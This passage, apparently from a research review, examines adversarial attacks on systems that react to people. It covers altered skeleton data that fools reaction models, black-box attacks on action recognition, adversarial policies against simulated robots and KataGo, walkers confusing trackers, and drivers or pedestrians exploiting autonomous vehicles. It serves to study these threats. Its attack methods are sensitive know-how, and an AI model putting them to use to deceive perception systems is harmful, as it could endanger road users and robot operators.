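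A percentage of the depth range is also a poor measure of how odd a movement looks, because a handshake spans only part of that range. How odd it looks depends on how far a shoulder or hand moves, and calculating that distance requires knowing how many metres the range covers. Yun and colleagues' paper doesn't give a conversion. *Kinects and Human Kinetics* puts the limit of reliable Kinect depth data at 4 metres, which would be a cautious guess for the range. But 7.8125 is exactly 10,000 divided by 1,280, which suggests that the dataset's makers rescaled a range of 10,000 millimetres. In that case, one unit is 1.28 metres.

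| Epsilon | Share of depth range | If the range is 4 m | If the range is 10 m | Result at this limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 1.0% | 4 cm | 10 cm | Most judges saw a punch in the sample they rated |
| 0.225 | 2.9% | 12 cm | 29 cm | Near-complete success against DeepGRU begins |
| 0.3 | 3.8% | 15 cm | 38 cm | Near-complete success against DeepGRU |
| 0.375 | 4.8% | 19 cm | 48 cm | Near-complete success against the TCN begins |
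| 0.45 | 5.8% | 23 cm | 58 cm | Near-complete success against the TCN |

The 10-metre reading seems more likely, because it explains an otherwise strange number. On that reading, the attack on DeepGRU could move a joint by about the length of a forearm. Even on the 4-metre reading, a movement of 12 to 23 centimetres is a visible lean or sway. These are upper limits, so some joints will have moved less. But the limit applies to each joint separately, so one joint can move forward while its neighbour moves back, changing the gap between them by up to twice the limit.

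According to *Evaluation of Pose Tracking Accuracy in the First and Second Generations* (2015), the first Kinect sensor typically measures depth to within about 1 to 4 centimetres at distances of 1 to 4 metres. Most of the changes in the table are several times larger than that. Such large changes are bad for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, but they may also help, because measurement error is less likely to hide them. The changes of 4 to 10 centimetres that were enough for a punch are closer to that error.

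Koren and colleagues themselves say the visitor gets punched because their "body does not stay straight". They require a successful attack to look natural enough to get past security, but they use epsilon to stand in for how natural it looks. Their 82 judges rated only the reactions, and no one was asked to rate the altered movements.

### What separates the experiment from a robot

No person performed the altered movements, and it isn't clear that anyone could, because changing only a joint's depth usually stretches or shrinks a bone. No camera had to pick them up either, although tracking software makes its own mistakes. Yun and colleagues warn that their skeleton data contains many tracking failures, such as an arm that gets stuck, especially when people move fast or overlap.

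It is also unclear how good the two models were to begin with, because Koren and colleagues don't report how accurately either one predicts reactions to unaltered movements. They held out four pairs of participants for testing, but six of the seven participants appear in those pairs, so every pair used for training includes at least one person from the test. A model trained on 300 recordings of seven people may be easier to fool than a commercial one, but it may not be, since large models trained on millions of pictures are also vulnerable to adversarial examples.

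The input was cleaner than a robot's would be. Yun and colleagues cut each recording by hand so that it starts and ends with both people standing. A robot in a lobby gets a continuous stream and has to detect when an interaction has begun. The Kinect also stood outside the pair and filmed both people at once, so "depth" means distance from that camera, not from the reactor. A robot watching a visitor through its own camera would have a different view, in which the same sway might appear as sideways movement.

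Finally, a robot still has to convert the predicted skeleton into its own movements. For *AIR-Act2Act* (2020), a dataset of interactions between elderly people and a partner, researchers converted the behaviours that a robot should learn into movements for NAO, a small humanoid. The conversion could weaken an attack, for instance if the robot's arm can't follow the predicted punch at full speed. Koren and colleagues tested neither this step nor any defence, and describe their results as a reason to develop defences.

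### Attacks on models that recognise actions

Many systems label the action they see, and a robot could then use the label to look up a response. An attacker would only have to change the label to make the robot choose the wrong one. Koren and colleagues cite several such attacks from 2019 and 2020, all on recordings of one person. Those attacks limited how far joint angles could change and how abruptly speed and acceleration could change. Koren and colleagues left such limits for later work.

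Diao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack*, go further on both realism and secrecy. Their attack, BASAR, never looks inside the model. It submits a movement, gets back the name of an action, and works from that alone. Given a movement $x$, it looks for the closest movement $x'$ that the model gives the wrong name $c$:

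$$\min_{x'}L(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_{x'}=c,\quad x'\in\mathcal M.$$

Here $L$ is distance and $\mathcal M$ is the set of natural movements. Diao and colleagues call a movement natural if its poses preserve the person's bone lengths and stay within the joints' limits. They also keep accelerations close to those of the original movement, because viewers quickly notice accelerations that look wrong.

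BASAR approaches the problem from the far side. It starts with a movement that the model already gives the wrong name, and brings it closer to $x$ without letting the name change. Each round has three parts:

1. The attack takes a small random step at right angles to the line between the current movement and $x$, to explore the boundary between the two names.
2. It takes a step straight towards $x$, giving $x'+\beta(x-x')$, where $\beta$ sets the length of the step.
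3. It replaces the result with a nearby natural movement, which undoes any stretched bones or impossible joint angles.

If a step makes the model label the movement correctly again, BASAR takes a shorter step instead. It stops when the movement is close enough to $x$ or when it runs out of rounds. Every attempt requires a query to the model, so the attack is better suited to someone working online than to someone standing in front of a robot.

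Diao and colleagues report that the attack works across several models and datasets, whether the attacker wants the model to give a movement any wrong name or a specific one. They also found that natural adversarial examples are common in human movement, although researchers had commonly assumed that adversarial examples lie outside the set of natural data. People who compared these natural examples with ordinary adversarial ones found them more realistic. The researchers call these movements "implementable" because the poses respect human anatomy, but this doesn't show that someone can perform them accurately enough to fool the model.

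In a picture, a smaller change is usually harder to see. Diao and colleagues argue that in a moving skeleton, a tiny change to one joint can stand out because it breaks the flow of the movement, while a larger change shared by all the joints can pass unnoticed. Changes to the spine were more visible and less effective than changes elsewhere, so BASAR gives joints different weights. If Diao and colleagues are right, we can't tell from epsilon alone whether the movements altered by Koren and colleagues' Adversarial Interaction Attack would look suspicious. A sway of 29 centimetres might look natural if the whole body moved with it, but the attack does nothing to ensure this.

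Diao and colleagues are also sceptical of attacks that rely on transfer, because success depends heavily on which model the attacker practises on. The gap between 80% and 30% in Koren and colleagues' experiment is an example, since an attacker who practised on DeepGRU would have done badly against the TCN.

### Attacks on motion prediction, and newer reaction models

A robot that works close to people may also forecast their next poses, for example to keep its arm out of the way. Duan and colleagues (2023) attacked such forecasting models. They searched for changes to a person's movements that would make the forecast as wrong as possible, under physical constraints meant to keep the movements natural. This untargeted attack could make a robot clumsy or unsafe, but it wouldn't let an intruder choose a specific reaction, such as a handshake.

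Reaction models have also changed since 2021. *Learning Reactive Human Motion Generation from Paired Interaction Data Using Transformer-Based Models* (2026) uses transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and trains them on 210,926 frames. Before training, the researchers give every skeleton the bone lengths of one standard humanoid but keep the direction from each joint to the next. If a robot did the same with live input, it would undo an attack that stretched a forearm but not one that changed the forearm's direction.

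*One for All* (2026), a model meant to work with skeletons from many kinds of sensor, still uses the SBU recordings. Its preprocessing shifts each recording so that the main actor's hips start at the same point. This removes an alteration that moves the whole body by a constant amount, but not one that changes over time. In both cases, the aim was to make recordings from different people or sensors comparable, and an attacker who knew about these steps could include them in the search for an effective alteration.

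Research on attacks against this part of the chain has continued, with a 2026 paper on black-box attacks against pose estimation and keypoint-based action recognition. But little of the field's research deals with how agents react to people. The survey by Li and colleagues, which shares two authors with the 2021 paper, lists the trustworthiness of human-agent interaction in open-ended situations as a challenge that researchers have overlooked. Its table of adversarial attacks on visual perception includes attacks on models that classify, detect and track objects, but none on models that work from skeletons.

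## Can a person carry out such an attack with their own body?

A person can probably perform some motion attacks but not others, depending on how much precision the movement needs. Changing pace beside another walker needs little precision, and researchers have confused tracking software by doing it. To reproduce the altered skeletons from Koren and colleagues, a person would have to correct each joint separately 15 times a second.

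### From a computed movement to a performed one

An attack computed on data ends in a list of positions. To use it, a person has to reach those positions with muscles and joints, at the right moments, and the agent's sensors have to record them accurately. Error creeps in at both stages. Suppose the attacker aims for a movement $m$ and the agent receives $m+e$, where $e$ is the combined error of body and sensor. With $h$ again standing for the probability of a harmful response and $F$ for the movements a body can perform, the best the attacker can achieve in one try is now

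$$\max_{m\in F}\ \mathbb{E}_e\,[h(m+e)].$$

This can be far lower than the maximum of $h$. A movement that always works when performed perfectly, but fails if a hand is five centimetres out, is less useful to a person than one that works half the time however clumsily they perform it.

The more details a trigger has, the less likely the attacker is to get them all right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trigger has 10 details and the attacker gets each one right 90% of the time. If the details are independent, all 10 will be right 35% of the time. With 45 details, the number of coordinates in one frame of Koren and colleagues' skeletons, the figure falls below 1%. The true odds would be better because real joints move together and a trigger may still work after a few mistakes, but it is hard to say how much better without a trial.

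Computed attacks can also allow movements that a human body can't make. In the tracker study, Wang, Man and colleagues cap their simulated walker's speed but not its acceleration. The walker can therefore go from 3.5 metres a second in one direction to the same speed in the opposite direction within a tenth of a second. That takes about seven times the acceleration of gravity, which is more than a person's legs can produce, though the computed paths may seldom need anything so extreme.

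Their calculation also requires the camera's position, angle and lens settings, because it converts every possible step on the ground into a change in the picture. An attacker could measure these in advance for a camera bolted to a roof. But a robot's camera moves with it, so if the robot turns or rolls forward in response to the attacker's first move, the rest of the computed movement no longer fits. The attacker then has to recalculate on the spot, because the robot won't return to its earlier position for a second try. The researchers mention a drone-mounted camera for measuring where people are and augmented reality for showing the attacker where to step, but an attacker who used these would be relying on equipment as well as their body.

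### Simulated robots that win by how they move

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) avoided impossible movements by giving the attacker a body from the start. Their attacker is a simulated humanoid robot that plays a physical game against another, the victim. The victim perceives the positions of the attacker's joints, and the attacker can change what the victim perceives only by moving.

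The victims had learned by playing against older versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. The researchers then froze them, as developers of safety-critical systems usually do with a model they have validated. Freezing makes the attacker's task much easier. Since the victim no longer learns, it is just another part of the environment, and the attacker faces an ordinary problem of trial and error. It looks for a way of behaving that maximises

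$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Bigr],$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the game at step $t$, $a_t$ is the attacker's action, $R$ is its reward, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The reward came only at the end of a game: positive for a win, negative for a loss or a draw. This is a black-box attack. Training took 20 million steps, less than 3% of what the victims had needed, or around eight hours on four processor cores.

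In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker beat the runner in 47% of games, while a blocker trained as an adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner. They replaced the blocker's real position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position. They changed nothing else about the games.

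| Blocker | Blocker's wins when the runner sees it | Blocker's wins when its position is masked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | At most 1% |

The masked runner, which couldn't see its opponent, did worse than an unmasked one against an ordinary blocker but won 99% of games against the adversary. The adversary's body was just as much in the way in those games, so its wins depend on the runner seeing it.

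Odd behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat the runner in You Shall Not Pass. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so an attacker had to search for a posture that worked. In a penalty shootout, however, such opponents won 30% to 50% of games.

A person would find the sumo version easier to copy. A sumo player loses by falling, so the adversary couldn't lie down. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, which most people can do, and in 88% of games one victim fell over while trying to tackle it. But an attack practised on one robot might work less well on another. Two other victims, trained in the same way from different random starting points, lost only 62% and 45% of games to their own adversaries, less than they lost to ordinary opponents.

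The attack was also much less effective when the sumo wrestlers had four legs. *Adversarial Policies* attributes this to the victim receiving fewer numbers about its opponent's joints (15 for a four-legged opponent, 24 for a humanoid), which gives the attacker less to manipulate. That may be right, but a four-legged victim is also harder to topple, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

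The researchers retrained the runner against its adversary, which cut the adversary's wins from 87% to around 10%. They then trained new adversaries against the retrained runner, and these won at least as often as the first one had, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. This is a cruder physical attack, since an obstacle on the floor doesn't depend on the victim misinterpreting anything.

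These results are closer to a physical attack than altered recordings are, because the adversary's body obeyed simulated gravity and couldn't stretch its bones. However, the victim received exact joint positions instead of camera images. The adversary's behaviour also looks random and uncoordinated, and a person could copy its pose more easily than its twitching. The experiments don't show whether the runner reacted to the pose or the twitching. The adversary also only had to make its victim fail, which is a broader goal than making a guard offer a handshake.

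Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a cooperative activity such as driving. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) later presented stronger adversaries for games that need not be zero-sum, which are closer to how people and robots meet in public.

### People who beat superhuman Go programs

The clearest case of a person using a weakness found by a machine comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The adversary could query a copy of KataGo's network without limit but couldn't see its parameters.

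KataGo plays better the more positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 positions it is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary still won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million positions, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. The adversary doesn't play Go well, and amateurs can beat it, but it defeats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

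Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection with the researchers. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the method against KataGo and four other programs. KataGo's developers have retrained it to resist the method, which is now harder to use but still works.

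People were better than the machine at using the attack against other Go programs. The adversary had trained only on KataGo, and it won just 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand even when the program examined 100,000 positions per move, and other players succeeded against ELF OpenGo. The adversary kept making choices that suited KataGo, whereas people understood the idea behind the trick and could adapt it to a different opponent. This is the most worrying part of the result for motion attacks, because a person can't repeat a computed movement exactly but may not have to if they can tell why it works.

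Still, a board game is only partial evidence about bodies:

- A stone lands exactly where the player puts it, and the program receives its position without noise. In the formula above, $e$ is zero.
- Players take turns and have time to think. A person in front of a robot has to move while the robot does.
- Pelrine could see the whole board, including everything KataGo reacted to. A visitor can't see what a robot's model has made of their posture.
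- A lost game costs nothing, and anyone can download KataGo and practise. The intruder from the earlier example can lose a fight, and may have no copy of the guard.

There are also reasons to expect robots to be easier targets than KataGo, which had trained for years against opponents trying to beat it. Most robots have had no such preparation. Wang, Gleave and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, though they concede that Go programs may instead be unusually vulnerable.

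### Confusing a tracker on foot

The tracker study is the only one in this section that tested real people's movements. It is also a second case of people simplifying a computed attack. Wang, Man and colleagues used their program to calculate paths from many random starting positions and found that every path could be reduced to one of two manoeuvres, depending on whether the attacker starts behind or ahead of the other walker. Both rely on a sudden change of speed, and neither requires the attacker to follow an exact line.

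To test the computed paths, the researchers ran 100 simulations in each of three settings: a surveillance camera above an open area, a stopped car with people crossing in front of it, and a moving car with people walking alongside. Members of the team then performed the two simple manoeuvres outdoors, with a camera on a rooftop or on the front of a Toyota Prius. They made about 40 attempts for each condition. The attacker got no feedback from the tracker, and the other walker walked straight ahead at a steady pace.

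The results for people crossing in front of the car in similar clothes show how uneven the step from computer to body is:

| Tracker | Computed path, simulated | Person, outdoors | Innocent crossings, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 100% | 37.5% | 16% |
| ByteTrack | 45% | 37.5% | 16% |
| OC-SORT | 69% | 35% | 10% |
| Deep OC-SORT | 74% | 30% | 12% |
| BoT-SORT | 78% | 37.5% | 10% |
| StrongSORT | 77% | 0% | 0% |

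A simulated success rate is a poor guide to what a person would manage. The paths were computed against SORT, so the other five rows in the second column show how well they transferred to other trackers. ByteTrack looks like the most resistant of the six in simulation, but outdoors it was among the easiest to confuse, and a person did nearly as well as the computed path. StrongSORT was harder for people to confuse, but the computed paths beat it 77% of the time in simulation. The researchers think its motion model protected it from human walkers by adapting to irregular movement. The computed paths succeeded either because they were more precise than a person can be or because the simulator supplied perfect outlines of each walker.

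Clothing mattered for some trackers. BoT-SORT also compares people's appearance, so its figure fell from 37.5% to 17.5% when one walker wore white and the other black. The figures for trackers that use only motion hardly changed. The researchers also tried DeepSORT, an older tracker that relies mainly on appearance. Attackers confused it in 50% to 75% of attempts, but innocent walkers also confused it 22.5% to 40% of the time, which means that DeepSORT's ordinary errors account for much of the attackers' rate.

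The attackers here had designed the manoeuvres themselves, which should have helped them. The cooperative walker never stepped aside, whereas a stranger might if someone behaved oddly next to them. But the attackers had not practised with feedback, and someone who could watch a tracker's output while rehearsing would probably improve.

Even a successful swap might not have made a car brake. In *Dynamic Deception*, a lone pedestrian wearing a printed pattern never stopped the simulated car.

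### Driving a car along a chosen path

Drivers can also carry out such an attack by moving their vehicle instead of their body. A driverless car uses the last two or three seconds of nearby vehicles' paths to predict where they will go. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) studied how far an attacker could distort that prediction by driving slightly differently.

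Their attack starts from a normal recorded path and shifts its points by up to one metre each. To steer the forecast in a chosen direction, it maximises the average deviation in that direction:

$$D=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}(p_t-s_t)^{\top}r_t,$$

where $L$ is the number of future points, $p_t$ is a predicted position, $s_t$ is where the vehicle will really be, and $r_t$ is an arrow of length one pointing left, right, forwards or backwards. An error to the right therefore doesn't count towards an attack that aims left. This makes the attack targeted in a loose sense, because the attacker chooses whether the car expects a lane change or a sudden slowdown.

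The attacks raised the average forecast error by 167% across three prediction models and three sets of recorded traffic. In 62.2% of attacks, the forecast deviated by more than 1.85 metres, half the width of a lane. The researchers consider a deviation that large likely to change what a car does. On the Apolloscape recordings of city traffic, shifts of at most 20 centimetres still made 27% of forecasts deviate by more than 1.85 metres. An attack that used only the model's outputs did about as well as the white-box attack, which had access to the model's internals.

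Keeping the forecast wrong was harder than making it wrong once. On the same city recordings, 53.6% of attacks on a single forecast passed the 1.85-metre mark, compared with 22% of attacks that had to distort every forecast for three seconds. Some errors could still be dangerous. In one example, the attacker's car drives straight beside the victim, but the forecast shows it cutting in, and the planning rules require braking at 12 metres per second squared, beyond the limit for normal driving. In a simulator, the researchers also got Baidu's Apollo 6.0 driving software to brake for a lane change that never happened.

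It is doubtful that a driver could do this by hand. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker follows the computed path exactly, and suggest that software might do the steering. They base their limits on speed and acceleration on the spread of values in each set of recordings, which for Apolloscape allows acceleration of up to 9.9 metres per second squared. A car brakes about that hard in an emergency stop, but few cars can speed up that fast. The limits for the other two sets were 1.5 and 2.6. The loose limit may partly explain why the error rose by 239% on Apolloscape, well above the overall average.

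Later work has made the paths more realistic. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) based its attack on a model of how vehicles steer and accelerate. Forecast errors rose by more than 50%, and simulated cars left the road or hit other vehicles. *SA-Attack* (2024) adds that a path should be smooth, since sharp turns and jerks would reveal the attacker.

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reduced the knowledge required to whether each candidate path has fooled the model. The attack moves step by step towards the smallest change that still does so. It made models misread a vehicle's intention in 41% to 81% of cases, with shifts under 45 centimetres, again on recorded data. The paper presents this as practical for real roads because it needs no access to the model's internals, but someone must still compare the model's forecast with the true path, over as many as 1,000 rounds. A car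 in traffic doesn't display its forecasts, so an attacker would need a copy of the system to rehearse on.

In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) replaced the attacking driver with a parked car. They argue that driving precisely along a computed path is hard, and that such a path works only if the victim travels at the expected speed. They put cardboard around the parked car, which made the victim's laser sensor misjudge the parked car's position and its software forecast that the car was pulling out. They chose the cardboard's positions to work on average across many speeds, much like the formula with $e$ above, and the attack worked on a real test car. It isn't a motion attack, since nobody has to move once the cardboard is in place, but it shows what researchers used instead when they wanted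 an attack that worked outside a computer.

### Which attacks need fine control

On this evidence, a person is unlikely to reproduce altered skeletons or computed driving paths without help from a machine, because both need fine control. Kneeling in front of a robot, standing in its way, and changing pace beside another walker need only coarse control.

An attack can move from one group to the other, though. The ring trick in Go and the tracker manoeuvres were both found through heavy computation, but people could use them without a computer once somebody had worked out the principle. Koren and colleagues didn't look for such a principle in their altered skeletons. If many of the successful alterations shared, say, a lean to one side, a person could practise the lean. If each one depends on its own pattern of small corrections, a person probably couldn't perform the attack. Searching for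 shared patterns would take little effort and would reveal more about the risk from intruders than another success rate on recorded data.

None of these studies tested a live person's movements against a physical robot that could react. The tracker study had real walkers but no machine that responded to them. Lou and colleagues attacked a real car, but they used cardboard. Colledanchise's robot was also real, but boxes blocked it, not a person. In the study by He and colleagues, real people tried to defeat a robot, but only in virtual reality.

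## Can an attacker exploit an agent that reads the scene correctly but follows predictable rules?

Yes. If an agent always stops for people, anyone can stop it by standing in front of it. The attacker only needs to know the rule, not compute a path or practice movements, and most people could guess that a driverless car will try not to hit them.

### The game of chicken at the kerb

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) treats a pedestrian and a car as players in a game of chicken. In the classic version, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crossing, each side wants to go first, and both do badly if neither gives way. Pedestrians usually let human drivers go first, even when the pedestrians have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted.

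Let $b$ be the benefit of crossing first instead of waiting, $c$ the cost of being hit, and $q$ the probability that the vehicle does not yield. If waiting counts as zero, stepping out is worth $(1-q)b-qc$. This is positive when

$$q<\frac{b}{b+c}.$$

With $b=1$ and $c=1{,}000$, the threshold is about 0.1%. A pedestrian who thinks that one driver in 500 won't stop should therefore wait. But a vehicle that always yields has $q=0$, so the pedestrian gains by stepping out, no matter how bad a collision would be.

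*Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) gives a similar example with hypothetical payoffs. Each cell lists the vehicle's payoff first and the pedestrian's second.

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian walks |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle yields | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Vehicle drives | 1, −1 | −100, −1,000 |

Walking is the better choice for the pedestrian here if the vehicle yields more than 99.8% of the time. The formula above gives the same threshold with $b=2$ and $c=999$, because the pedestrian now loses a point by waiting.

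The table has two stable outcomes, in which neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Either the vehicle yields and the pedestrian walks, or the vehicle drives and the pedestrian waits. Each side prefers a different outcome, so whoever can convince the other that they won't give way has the advantage. Millard-Ball remarks that a sociopath who would rather die than lose plays this game well. A pedestrian may doubt that a human driver will yield, but has no such doubt about a car known never to risk a collision. Cyclists and other driverless cars could also exploit this by cutting in and relying on the car behind to brake.

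Millard-Ball acknowledges that nobody can rely on a car to stop when it has no room to do so. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, plus the distance it travels before the brakes act. If someone steps out closer than that, $q$ is high however cautiously the car is programmed. The rule is therefore easiest to exploit when vehicles move slowly, as minibuses and delivery robots do.

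Real encounters also take longer than a single decision. Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle*, use a version called sequential chicken. A car and a pedestrian approach the same point on a track of squares, and on every turn each chooses to advance one square or two. Delay costs both of them a little, and a crash costs both of them a lot. If they have $y$ and $x$ squares left, the value of their position is the value of a small game made up of the four positions that could come next:

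$$v_{y,x}=v\begin{pmatrix}v_{y-1,x-1}&v_{y-1,x-2}\\v_{y-2,x-1}&v_{y-2,x-2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The pedestrian and the car can each slow down after seeing what the other does. But a pedestrian who knows that the car will always slow down in time has no reason to slow down.

Şahin and colleagues point out that law and social norms also affect the choice. If a pedestrian expects a penalty of cost $f$ with probability $s$, a simplified form of their condition for stepping out is

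$$q<\frac{b-sf}{b+c}.$$

When $q=0$, the pedestrian stays on the kerb only if the expected penalty $sf$ is at least as large as the benefit of crossing. The penalty could be a fine or other people's disapproval.

### Minibuses in La Rochelle, Trikala and Oslo

Between 2014 and 2016, the CityMobil2 project ran driverless minibuses in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. The minibuses stopped whenever a pedestrian stepped in front of them. Camara and colleagues report that after a few days some pedestrians seemed to have learnt this and began stepping out on purpose, about once every three hours.

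They cite *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* (Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2019), which analysed 22 hours of video from the two cities. Cameras on one minibus recorded what happened around it.

If the rate applies to all the footage, there were about seven incidents, so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every hour and a half to one every eight hours. The footage is also poorly suited to showing how people learnt, because recording began months after each service did. La Rochelle's service began in November 2014, but the recordings come from a single week in March 2015. In Trikala, the gap was about four months. Observers also had to infer intent from the video, and someone testing the brakes can look much like someone who misjudged the gap between themselves and the vehicle.

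Most people in the footage seem to have behaved carefully. Madigan and colleagues found that pedestrians and cyclists appeared to leave the minibus as much space as possible when they had room. Riskier behaviour was more likely where the road was too narrow to keep them apart, and some cyclists rode close alongside the minibus instead of waiting. Women and older people were more cautious than men and younger people. Still, at the reported rate, a minibus running nine hours a day would meet three deliberate obstructions in that time, which is enough to bother an operator.

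*Video observation of encounters between the automated shuttles* examined 220 hours of video from Oslo and identified 83 encounters between driverless shuttles and other road users. Some people there also misused the shuttles' defensive driving style. According to the study, frequent hard stops could endanger passengers and make it more likely that another vehicle will hit the shuttle from behind. A shuttle can therefore hurt someone by stopping for a person, even when it has judged the scene correctly.

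### Experiments on exploiting cautious machines

Şahin and colleagues tested the pedestrian's choice in virtual reality. Their 36 participants delivered pizzas across a simulated street for points, which they believed would affect their pay. Cars came in two waves, with a gap of about three seconds between them. Participants could step out into the gap or wait for the second wave to pass.

The first car after the gap was either automated or driven by a human. The automated cars always yielded, as the researchers had told participants. Human drivers stopped only if a participant signalled to them, and even then only half did. In some trials a police officer, or a mother and child waiting to cross, stood nearby.

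The researchers analysed the results twice. The first analysis compared automated cars with human drivers who might not stop. The second tried to equalise the risk by using only trials in which the human driver stopped or would have stopped if asked. The table gives the crossing probabilities predicted by their statistical models.

| Situation | Human drivers might not stop | Risk equalised |
|---|---|---|
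| Automated car | 73% | 71% |
| Human driver | 26% | 72% |
| Nobody else present | 38% | 81% |
| Police officer present | 16% | 36% |
| Mother and child waiting | 39% | 73% |

The gap between 73% and 26% overstates the difference in behaviour, because the 26% leaves out people who crossed after getting a driver to stop. With them included, participants crossed in 71% of trials with automated cars and 57% with human drivers.

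The second analysis found no difference in how people responded to automated cars and human drivers. This fits the threshold, since people responded to the risk of being hit and not to who was driving. This comparison is weaker than the first because it selected trials partly by what participants had done.

The police officer clearly deterred people, but the scoring may explain much of this. In urgent trials, crossing early earned two points and waiting earned one. In half of the trials with an officer, the officer stopped participants who stepped out, and they earned nothing. With an officer present, crossing therefore earned one point on average, the same as waiting. Participants didn't know the exact odds, but they knew they could lose their points.

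A waiting mother and child, who could disapprove but not impose a penalty, did not significantly change how often people crossed overall. When the risk was equalised, their presence cut crossing in front of human drivers by 19 percentage points but made almost no difference in front of automated cars. This hints that people may be less embarrassed to hold up a machine, but it is one result among several comparisons in a small study. Most participants said they would generally follow the rules in front of children in real traffic.

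The participants were young, with an average age of 25, and rated the virtual street as unrealistic. They also knew in advance that the automated cars would yield. People in a real street would have to discover this for themselves, though some do so quickly. Şahin and colleagues mention an earlier virtual-reality study in which teenagers realised that the vehicles were reacting to them and played with them by moving back and forth in the road.

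Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested whether people also have fewer scruples about exploiting machines. Participants played economic games for small sums against either an anonymous human or an AI system. In one of these, the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player with the decision. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing.

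Among second players, 75% chose to share when the first player was human and 34% when it was an AI. They expected about as much trust from the AI as from a human, so suspicion doesn't explain the difference. Karpus and colleagues report that participants felt guilty about exploiting humans but not AI.

Karpus and colleagues also had participants play Chicken. Two players who both gave way got 70 points each, and two who both refused got nothing. If only one gave way, that player got 20 and the other got 100. Participants gave way to humans 69% of the time and to AI 56% of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where refusing to cooperate always earns more points, cooperation fell from 49% with humans to 36% with AI. The evidence for these two differences is weaker than for the Trust result, because they used one-sided tests and both differences would narrowly miss the usual 5% significance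 level in a two-sided test.

A wish to beat the machine doesn't seem to be the main reason. In a fourth game, the Stag Hunt, a player could beat a cooperative partner only by accepting a smaller payoff than cooperating would have earned. Participants cooperated almost as often with AI (80%) as with humans (86%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

The stakes in this chicken game are much lower than those on a street. Each point was worth two US cents, so a "crash" cost a player 40 cents compared with giving way. Refusing to give way earns more on average unless the chance that the other player also refuses is above 60%, whereas the pedestrian's threshold was 0.1%. The game shows how willing people are to take advantage of a machine when they risk almost nothing. Pedestrians are in much the same position when a vehicle always yields.

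Guilt might explain why the two studies got different results. Şahin and colleagues found no difference between humans and machines once the risk was equal, but their human drivers had agreed to stop and flashed their headlights to say so. Participants who crossed in front of them had little to feel guilty about, while in the other study, a second player who kept all the money was betraying someone. Guilt might therefore protect human drivers from people who force them to stop, but not from people who ask them to.

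Experiments like these can also make people look bolder than they are. In earlier laboratory games by Camara and colleagues, participants cared more about saving time than avoiding collisions because they wanted to win. In virtual reality, with a car approaching, people crossed more cautiously, and in some scenarios most did not expect the car to stop. People who don't know that a machine will yield can't exploit that, so exploitation may increase as driverless vehicles become familiar.

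### Stopping for things that might move

An attacker may not even have to enter the road, since a cautious vehicle also slows down for people who might. The payoffs from Şahin and colleagues show how little suspicion this takes. Yielding to someone who stays on the kerb costs the vehicle 2 points compared with driving on. Driving into someone who walks costs it 99 points more than yielding. The vehicle should therefore yield when the chance that the person steps out is above

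$$\frac{2}{2+99}\approx 2\%.$$

If the vehicle lost 1,000 points in a collision, as the pedestrian does, the threshold would fall to 0.2%. A person leaning towards the road could easily seem that likely to step out. The vehicle would be right to slow down, because people who lean towards the road step out more often than people who look at their phones. But this person may be leaning only to make it slow down.

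Harmless objects can cause the same problem. A box at the roadside won't move into traffic on its own, but a planner that allows for the box moving, or for a child behind it, may slow down or stop. Colledanchise's boxes kept a robot from finishing its task, and Zhang and colleagues got Apollo to brake for a lane change that never happened. Both responses were reasonable for the situation the software had inferred, but they were also useful to an attacker.

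A planner that stops and waits for the way to clear could also wait indefinitely if the obstacle is a box, which won't move away as a pedestrian usually does. Camara and colleagues avoided this because their mathematics required every encounter to end. Their virtual car slowed down without ever stopping completely, which a real car can't safely do when somebody is standing in front of it.

Designers could require stronger evidence before the planner stops the car. That would reduce needless stops, but the car would also stop later for a child who really was about to run into the road.

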